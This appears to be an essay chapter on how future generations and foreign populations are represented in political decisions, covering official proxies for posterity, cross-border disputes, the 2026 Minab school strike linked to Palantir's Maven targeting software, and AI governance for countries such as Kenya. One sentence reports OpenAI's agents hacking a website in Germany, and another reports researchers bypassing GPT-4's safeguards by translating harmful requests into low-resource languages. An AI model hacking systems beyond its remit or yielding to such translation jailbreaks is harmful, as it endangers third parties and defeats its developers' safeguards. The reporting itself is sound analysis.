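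Even a devoted proxy for future people can make mistakes, and they cannot correct it. Households neglected by a consumer advocate can complain to the legislators who fund the office, but people born in the next century cannot complain about our nuclear waste in time to get anyone dismissed. Because future people cannot object, advocates of almost any cause can easily claim to speak for them. Supporters of nuclear power can say that future people need a stable climate, while opponents can say that they will not want to guard our waste. One politician cuts spending to spare them debt, while another borrows to build them railways.

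Lindblom would probably welcome the rivalry, because each proxy has a reason to expose the other's weak arguments, which helps settle questions of fact such as how long the drums will last. But the people judging those arguments are alive now and have their own interests. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, suggest asking instead whether future people could reasonably be expected to accept a given proxy. They favour communities that climate change is already harming, because their experience is closest to what later generations will face. These communities would bring relevant knowledge, but they also have urgent needs of their own, such as protection from regular flooding.

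Another difficulty is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it has changed who exists. If the town chooses the drums, the people who later drink the water may owe their existence to that choice. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the choice made any of them worse off. Thompson concludes that we need to represent something like the value of human flourishing in the future, rather than the claims of particular individuals. This is compatible with Lindblom's view, which requires only that values have a holder.

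Kavka and Warren wanted future people to have representatives in the legislature. Later writers disagreed about who should elect them. One proposal gives a second vote to members of environmental groups, and another gives one to everybody. Thompson objects that any number of seats would be arbitrary, and that extra votes for some citizens would violate political equality. He prefers trustees outside the legislature, modelled on the Roman tribunes, who could block laws on behalf of the common people. His trustees could suspend a measure until a court had reviewed it, or make a government publish a statement justifying its effects on posterity. He hopes the trustees would grow into the role, as people often do.

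Thompson limits the trustees' job to protecting future citizens' ability to govern themselves, because we know so little about what else those citizens will want. This keeps the trustees from passing off their own preferences as those of future people. But it would leave out the dye works, since a town's water can be poisoned even when its elections work well. Thompson thinks we can be fairly sure that nobody will want toxic chemicals or foul air, which seems a good enough reason to let a trustee object to them.

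### What voters reward

Politicians would represent future people better if voters rewarded them for looking ahead. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American federal spending on natural disasters. They compared how relief spending after a disaster and preparedness spending beforehand, such as flood control, related to each county's vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for the party's previous vote, disaster damage and lasting differences between counties.

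Relief won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, which works out at roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Preparedness had no detectable effect. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. (The $15 is an average over past projects. The next project would probably achieve less, since governments tend to start with the most pressing ones.)

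Most of the people this spending protects are alive and own the houses at risk. If they do not reward a president for protecting their own property, they are unlikely to reward him for protecting somebody else's in the next century. Still, the result may have less to do with time than it seems. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Voters may simply reward direct payments, but that would not help future people, who cannot receive them.

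Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters are indifferent to disaster prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant less spending on relief or higher taxes, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People do not always mean what they tell pollsters, but ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

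Both findings can be true. Survey respondents are told what a candidate has done, but real voters may never hear about a repaired levee. They hear about relief because it follows a disaster that is in the news. Other research that Gilens and colleagues cite found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, politicians neglect the future partly because they misjudge what current voters want, and better publicity might help. But its effects could wear off quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

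### Three official proxies

Some governments have created bodies to speak for future people. Rose searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25, the earliest from 1993. Nine were independent guardians, chosen mainly for their expertise. Six were committees of legislators or civil servants, and ten were councils on which unions, businesses, environmental groups and others had seats. The United States has never had one at the national level. Rose could not compare the bodies' staffing and funding because comparable figures do not exist.

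Israel's office for representing future people was among the strongest. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations, and a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, took the post with a small staff. He could examine bills in almost any field, speak in committee, propose legislation, and hold up a bill while he prepared his opinion. The delay was temporary, but a bill that misses the end of a session may die, so its sponsors had a reason to negotiate with him over the interests of future people.

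Shoham worked on dozens of bills, on subjects including preventive healthcare and the coast. In 2004 the Knesset passed a law that restricts building within 100 metres of the shore. Environmental groups had campaigned for coastal protection for years, so it is hard to say how much credit he deserves. When his term ended, the Knesset did not appoint a successor. Members had complained about the office's cost and its interference in their work. According to Rose, the post formally existed long after anybody held it.

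Hungary's parliament chose an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its first Ombudsman for Future Generations in 2008. He had about thirty staff, could investigate complaints from the public, and was the only proxy in Rose's survey who could go to court. The constitution protected his office, but in 2010 an election gave one party alliance enough seats to write a new constitution. Since 2012 the job has belonged to a deputy of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who has to go through the commissioner to reach the government.

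The weaker office has still had some influence. Hungarian legislators voted to let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit, which would have made groundwater much harder to protect. The deputy commissioner, Gyula Bándi, argued against the change. President János Áder, who took a strong interest in water, sent the law to the Constitutional Court, and in 2018 the court struck it down, partly for the sake of future generations. Bándi could not have done this without a president who agreed with him, and a future president might not agree.

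Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and created a commissioner to advise and monitor them. In its early years the commissioner's office had roughly £1.5 million a year. The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anybody, but can review a public body and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. The duties are also hard to enforce. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure because she thought the Act's wording was too general.

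The best-known case concerns a proposed £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued publicly that it did not fit the Act. A planning inspector recommended building it anyway, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in June 2019. He said cost was his main reason, but that he would have rejected the road for its environmental effects even if Wales could have afforded it. Howe's public opposition may have made the environmental reason easier to give. She served her full term, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

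### Courts and declarations

Judges can protect future people without a special office, and it is harder for a government to leave a whole constitutional court vacant than a commissioner's post. The clearest example is the March 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a 2019 climate law. The law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but included few provisions for the years after that. Government advisers had estimated that Germany's share of a global limit allowed it to emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The law would have left less than one billion tonnes of this for the years after 2030.

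The court reasoned that people would then have to cut emissions so abruptly that they would lose much of their freedom, since almost everything they did still involved emissions. It ordered the legislature to plan beyond 2030. Parliament responded within months, in an election year, by raising the 2030 target to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the yearly limits on individual sectors such as transport, but kept the overall targets.

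The judgment protected future people only indirectly. The court held that the unborn have no fundamental rights that anyone can assert in a lawsuit. The complainants won because many of them were young and would have to live under the later restrictions. Environmental organisations could not sue as advocates for nature. The ruling therefore helps people in the next century so long as they need the same things as somebody who is twenty today. A lawsuit over the drums might well fail, because no living resident would lose anything.

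International bodies have mostly made promises. Proposals for a guardian of future generations at the United Nations are decades old, but when Thompson wrote in 2010, member states had always blocked them. In September 2024 governments adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take account of later people's needs. They only took note of the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a special envoy, and arranged to review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

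At the same summit, governments adopted a Global Digital Compact, which led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel on artificial intelligence in August 2025 to inform governments about its risks and opportunities. The panel does not represent future people, but it may notice dangers to them. It also had support from governments that wanted advice now, which an envoy for future generations largely lacks.

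In December 2024 Glenn Micallef of Malta became the first European commissioner with intergenerational fairness in his title, alongside youth, culture and sport. His instructions were to draw up a strategy, and the Commission consulted a panel of randomly chosen citizens about it in 2025. The combined duties could lead him to favour today's young people over those born after they have died, because the young can write to him.

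### When an office becomes inconvenient

Creating an office meets the first of the five conditions, since a law can provide a watchdog for people who will never organise one. These offices can also notice threats fairly well, because somebody has the job of reading proposals with the year 2100 in mind. Their access is patchier. All the bodies Rose studied could help set the agenda, but fewer than half took part in drafting policy, and only Israel's had a role when legislators adopted it. Most therefore speak either early, when officials can easily forget what they said, or after the decision.

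Bodies that speak for future people usually lack weight. Rose found only four with any power to make officials deal openly with their objections, for example by requiring a written answer. A body also needs weight to act in time. Shoham could delay a bill, which gave him time to change it, whereas a commissioner who can only advise has to hope that the government will wait.

The two offices with the widest range of powers in the survey, Israel's commissioner and Hungary's ombudsman, both lost them amid political quarrels and changes of government. Israel's office ceased to exist, while Hungary's lost its independent access and most of its influence. France had a council for future generations under the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, but he resigned in 1995 when President Jacques Chirac resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific, and nobody filled the council's empty seats.

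Only four of the nine independent guardians in Rose's survey still existed in 2022, compared with eight of the ten stakeholder councils. The numbers are small, and two of the five lost guardians had successors. But a plausible reason for the difference is that councils give seats to unions and businesses, which would object to losing them. Consumer advocates have lasted in American states partly because a governor who abolished one would have to explain the next electricity bill to voters. If a government abolished a commissioner for future generations, voters would not see any loss to themselves.

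Giving the office some living clients might help protect its independence, but would not guarantee it. Residents brought Hungary's ombudsman complaints about pollution in their own neighbourhoods, yet a government with two-thirds of the seats in parliament still took away his independence.

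## Who speaks for foreign populations exposed to a decision

People in other countries, unlike people not yet born, can complain about a decision that affects them, but the officials they need to reach often have no reason to listen. A farmer may live downwind of a smelter across the border, a factory worker's job may depend on another country's tariffs, and a family may live beside a building that a foreign air force has listed as a target. None of them can vote in the state whose decisions affect them.

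Lindblom's 1959 claim did not cover foreign populations. It was about a society like the United States, whose members are free to combine and whose agencies respond to the groups they form. Many foreigners are not free to organise at home. Even when they are, an American agency has little to fear from a group whose members cannot vote in American elections or legally give money to a candidate.

A foreign population that no one defends is therefore not a counterexample to Lindblom's claim. But officials whose decisions affect people abroad can't safely follow his advice to leave some values to others, because no one else may be looking after those values.

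Lindblom's wider theory fits relations between states fairly well, since states have no central coordinator. But the theory's main weakness is also extreme in world politics, because governments defer most to those who can hurt them.

### A say for everyone affected

Many political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This all-affected principle goes back to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to people's wish for some control over the forces that shape their lives. Fung and Gray point out that democracies organised by territory give affected outsiders no democratic way to protect themselves.

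Robert Goodin, who had criticised Lindblom's small steps in 1979, worked out what the principle implies in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A country cannot decide by vote who belongs to its electorate, because it would first have to know who could vote on that question. Most democracies define the electorate by territory or nationality. Goodin thought this made sense mainly because people who live near each other tend to have interlocking interests. If that is why they should vote together, the same reason applies to people across a border whose interests interlock just as much.

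It is hard to say in advance whom a decision will affect. Suppose a parliament votes on a nuclear reactor near the border. The neighbours are at risk, and should have had a vote, only if it approves the reactor. Nobody could draw up the electoral roll until the votes were in, but the result might depend on who was on the roll. Goodin concluded that the electorate must include everyone whom any outcome could affect. Since a parliament could take up almost any question, almost everybody in the world would get a vote on almost everything.

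Goodin accepted this in principle, but many critics consider it the main objection. Eight billion people could not follow the business of every town council, and people barely affected by a decision would outvote those with the most at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. That would help the reactor's neighbours, but somebody would have to measure everyone's stake, and each side would dispute the measurements.

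Goodin also considered substitutes for the vote, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate those it harms. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, later argued that an ideal world would need no limit on who votes but would still need limits on what voters could decide. Lindblom's own standard doesn't require a vote. An interest needs only an effective defender, and foreigners can find one in several ways.

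### Governments and lobbyists

A foreign population's most obvious defender is its own government. In the 1920s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and timber in the state of Washington. The farmers there could not vote in Canada, but the United States took up their complaint. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932, and an arbitration tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another, and it ordered controls on the smelter.

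The farmers waited more than a decade, even though they had a powerful government dealing with a friendly neighbour. Cubans have had less success with the American trade embargo. The UN General Assembly has called for its end almost every year since 1992, usually with only a few countries voting against, but the embargo is still in force. Diplomacy also does little for people whose own government depends on the state harming them or regards them as enemies.

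Foreign companies and governments can hire lobbyists. Gawande, Krishna and Robbins (2006), in *Foreign Lobbies and US Trade Policy*, found that American industries with more foreign lobbying tended to have lower tariffs and lower non-tariff barriers, such as import quotas. The pattern held when they allowed for many other influences on trade policy. Causation might partly run the other way, since low barriers attract exporters, who then have a reason to lobby to keep them low.

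American shoppers probably benefited too. Each gains only a little from cheaper imports, so by Olson's reasoning few will campaign for lower tariffs, and a foreign exporter may be the only one who does. But such campaigning works less well when relations are hostile. During the tariff war with China that began in 2018, American firms could ask for exemptions, and officials overwhelmingly rejected requests from those that owned subsidiaries in China.

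Lobbying leaves out people who have nothing to sell abroad. A foreign garment manufacturer can pay a Washington law firm to argue against a tariff, and its workers will gain if the factory stays open, but they can't count on the firm to ask for safer factories.

### Relatives, allies and neighbours

Foreigners sometimes have relatives who vote in the country making the decision. In 1994 President Bill Clinton gave a visa to Gerry Adams, the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, over the British government's objections. Irish Americans had pressed him to do it, and many people credit the visit with helping bring about the ceasefire the Irish Republican Army declared that summer.

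But emigrants may not want what the people they left behind want. Many Cuban Americans have supported the embargo that their relatives in Cuba live under. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, exiles around Ahmed Chalabi introduced American officials and journalists to defectors whose stories about Iraqi weapons turned out to be false. Iraqis still in the country had no way to contradict them in Washington. Countries with few emigrants, such as the Maldives, get little help from this channel.

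People without relatives abroad may find allies there. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes a "boomerang pattern" in which citizens whose government refuses to hear them take their case to groups in other countries. Those groups get their own governments or international organisations to put pressure on the citizens' government. The pattern can also work against a decision made abroad, if the allies are in the country or organisation that makes it.

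In the early 1980s the World Bank helped pay for a road and settlement programme in the Brazilian Amazon. Settlers cleared the forest and moved onto the land of indigenous people, who had no vote at the Bank. Brazilian critics worked with environmental groups in Washington, which persuaded members of Congress to hold hearings. Congress supplies part of the Bank's money. The Bank suspended its payments in 1985, but by then settlers had cleared large areas. In 1993, after a similar dispute over a dam in India, the Bank created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people its projects harm.

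Keck and Sikkink found that such campaigns do best when the harm is bodily, the victims seem innocent, and it is easy to see who is responsible. A tariff that slowly impoverishes a town has none of these features. The allies also choose their causes. *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), by Clifford Bob, describes how the Ogoni people of Nigeria failed to interest Western organisations in their rights as a minority, but got much more help once they presented their struggle as one against pollution by the oil company Shell.

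A treaty can require a country to hear its neighbours even if they have not campaigned for it. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that is likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border must notify the countries at risk. It must assess the effects, let the public in those countries comment on equal terms with its own, consult their governments, and take due account of the results, but it may then go ahead with the project.

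Belarus built a nuclear power station about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. Lithuania complained that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of site, and in 2019 the members of the Espoo Convention, a treaty on cross-border environmental impact assessment, agreed that Belarus had broken its rules. The first reactor began supplying electricity in 2020. The convention does nothing for people in countries outside it, and it covers projects such as refineries and reactors but not the training of an AI model. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

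These channels can be judged by the same five conditions as any other watchdog.

| Channel | Exists | Notices the threat | Has access | Has weight | Acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own government | For nearly everyone, at least formally | If it has the staff or its citizens complain | Embassies and some courts | As much as it can offer or withhold | Rarely, if the harm is sudden |
| Foreign lobbying | For exporters and governments with money | Usually well | Good, unless relations are hostile | Considerable on trade | Often, because trade measures take months |
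| Diaspora | For countries with many emigrants | Unevenly | Through voters and legislators | High in a few places | Sometimes |
| Allies abroad | If a group adopts the cause | Mostly after visible harm | Press, legislatures and lenders | High if the target needs money or a good name | Usually late |
| Espoo Convention | In member countries | Before the project starts | A right to comment and consult | No power to block | Yes, if the builder complies |

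### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and nobody has produced a final count.

The United States has not accepted responsibility, but strong evidence suggests it carried out the strike. An investigation described in the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* found that at least one American missile hit the school, and American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

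*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. American databases still listed the site of a school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Builders had apparently walled the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database.

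Someone in the American military had noted the most important fact seven years before the strike, but the note never reached the people who planned it, who could have acted on it.

AI's role is less certain. The military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Staff entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. According to Bloomberg's sources, some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it is not clear why. This resembles Sagan's fear that guards would slacken because they expected other guards to catch problems, except that these users expected a computer program to catch them.

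Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. It has since added features that look for inconsistencies and have reportedly caught some. However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, better warnings alone would not have saved the school.

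People can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2026 AI clearly changed the pace. Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors.

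Little evidence suggests that faster targeting has made civilians safer elsewhere. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, although the American campaign may have changed in other ways at the same time.

### What had become of the Pentagon's own watchdogs

The people of Minab once had a defender inside the American military. In 2022, after reporters exposed a series of mistaken air strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. ProPublica reports that around 200 people worked on it, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. They were supposed to map where civilians were before an attack and investigate afterwards if something went wrong.

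By the time of the strike, fewer than 20 of these people remained. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. Torpey reports that nobody from any of the teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Ten people dividing the first day's thousand targets would have had a hundred each to check, which is a lot but not absurd if they had begun weeks ahead, whereas one person could not have checked them all. The full team might still have missed the school or failed to get it removed from the list, but the website would have been easy to find.

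Senior officers advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, but he cut it anyway (Rose and Allam, 2026). Congress had written the centre and the policy into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish either one without Congress, as Just Security explains. It could still let them decay. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the programme's steering committee had stopped meeting and that regional commands had shed most of their specialists. The military also stopped funding a database that could have helped it check reports of civilian deaths, according to The Intercept (2026). A former official told The Intercept that the Pentagon kept a remnant of the programme mainly so that it could say it was following the law.

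The victims have had many defenders since the strike. Within two weeks, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for accountability. The Associated Press reported that more than 45 senators asked whether the United States was responsible and criticised the cuts to the civilian-harm offices. More than 120 House Democrats asked what Maven had contributed, but had received no public answer by September. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was nearly over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

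In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It accused the military of acting recklessly, not of knowingly bombing a school. Its findings are not binding, and the White House rejected them.

The Iranian government officially speaks for the victims, and it has raised the use of AI in the war at the UN Security Council. But the same UN mission accused that government of murdering and torturing its own citizens. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, quoted the mission's chair, who described Iranians as caught between the foreign military campaign and repression at home. An Iranian parent who wanted an honest inquiry could not safely trust either government to provide one.

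Some compensation may come eventually. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and the two countries settled in 1996, eight years after the attack, with $61.8 million for the victims' families. The pressure may also protect other people, since Rose and Allam report that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme. But Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group that held the meeting.

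### Countries that build no frontier AI

No company in Kenya builds the most advanced AI models, but the country depends heavily on computer systems that people could use such models to attack. Tens of millions of Kenyans use M-Pesa, a service that moves money by mobile phone. If criminals used an American or Chinese model to shut it down, many people could not buy food or pay rent. Kenyans cannot vote for the legislators who regulate the model's developer, and their government has no right to test the model before release.

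Foreign populations get some protection by coincidence. Americans don't want criminals to use AI against banks, so a safeguard that an American tester demands may also protect banks in Nairobi. Kenyans and Americans have nearly the same interest in preventing a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, but their interests diverge more on local dangers. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu, and got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 about 79% of the time. The same requests in English almost never worked. GPT-4 is long obsolete and the gap may have narrowed, but the finding suggests that its developers had mostly tested it in the languages they knew best.

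Foreigners can also be slow to learn of an accident, as Germans were when OpenAI's agents hacked a website in their country. Germany at least belongs to the European Union, which has legal powers over AI companies and a market they would not want to lose. Kenya has less leverage, because a developer would lose much less by leaving.

Kenya has more of a voice in international discussions than most countries in its position. It signed the declaration on AI risks at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, and joined a network of government testers the following year. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced voluntary promises, including one by 16 companies in 2024 to publish plans for handling severe risks. Attendance depends on the host's invitation. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries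 took part in none.

The UN's own bodies are open to everyone. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, with no more than two from the same country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss its findings. Meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The two bodies could help Kenya a good deal in noticing threats, since it can't afford a large testing institute of its own. But the panel has no right to inspect a company's unreleased models, and the Dialogue can't order anyone to do anything. Both deal only with civilian uses, so the strike on Minab would be outside their remit.

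Governments discuss military AI in separate talks. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. The Science Diplomat reported that they had discussed the subject for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

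These talks proceed by consensus, which favors countries that want no rules. Kenya can block a text as easily as the United States can, but whoever blocks it, the countries that want no rules get what they want. In 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons and only three voted against, but the majority could not turn this into a treaty that bound the others. New rules might not have helped in Minab, because as far as anyone has reported, Maven recommended the target and people approved it.

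### A world body and its owners

A central international body could give a Kenyan's or an Iranian's interests the same weight as an American's, but whether it would depends on who controlled it.

An international body controlled by the most powerful states will rarely act against them. The United States and four other countries can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so the Council can't order the Pentagon to publish its findings on Minab. Powerful states may also leave a body they don't control. The Trump administration had already withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, and the State Department cited the withdrawal when it dismissed the mission's report.

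Choosing a fairer voting rule is also difficult. One vote per country would give Tuvalu's 10,000 people as much weight as India's 1.4 billion, while votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total. Under either rule governments would cast the votes, so a world body would rely on the same flawed spokesmen as diplomacy does now, including some that treat their own citizens as Iran's government does.

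The best precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1990, its members have been able to tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the industrial and the developing countries. The two groups also have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the protocol's fund. Poorer countries have real influence over a decision that affects everybody, and every country eventually joined.

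But the leading countries had their own good reasons to agree. Their citizens would also get skin cancer, and their chemical companies could sell the substitutes. With AI, the leading countries share the danger of a catastrophe but also hope to gain an advantage over each other, so they have less reason to give Kenya half the seats on any body that could slow them down.

They might more readily accept a duty to report accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to its neighbours, and the outside world learned of the disaster two days later, when a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border. A similar rule for AI would give Kenya no power over OpenAI, but M-Pesa's engineers could learn of a dangerous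 incident in time to protect their systems.

No government will tell another which buildings it is about to bomb, so this would not have helped in Minab. Someone inside the Pentagon had to check the site, and needed the time to look it up and the authority to take it off the list. Congress can restore the staff and money for that, and could forbid the Pentagon from letting them lapse again. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* described the people who suffer most from war as "civilians with no power in the decisions that led to conflict". Congress has that power, but its members answer to American voters, so the office will probably last only as long as enough of those voters, or enough officers, care what happens to foreigners.
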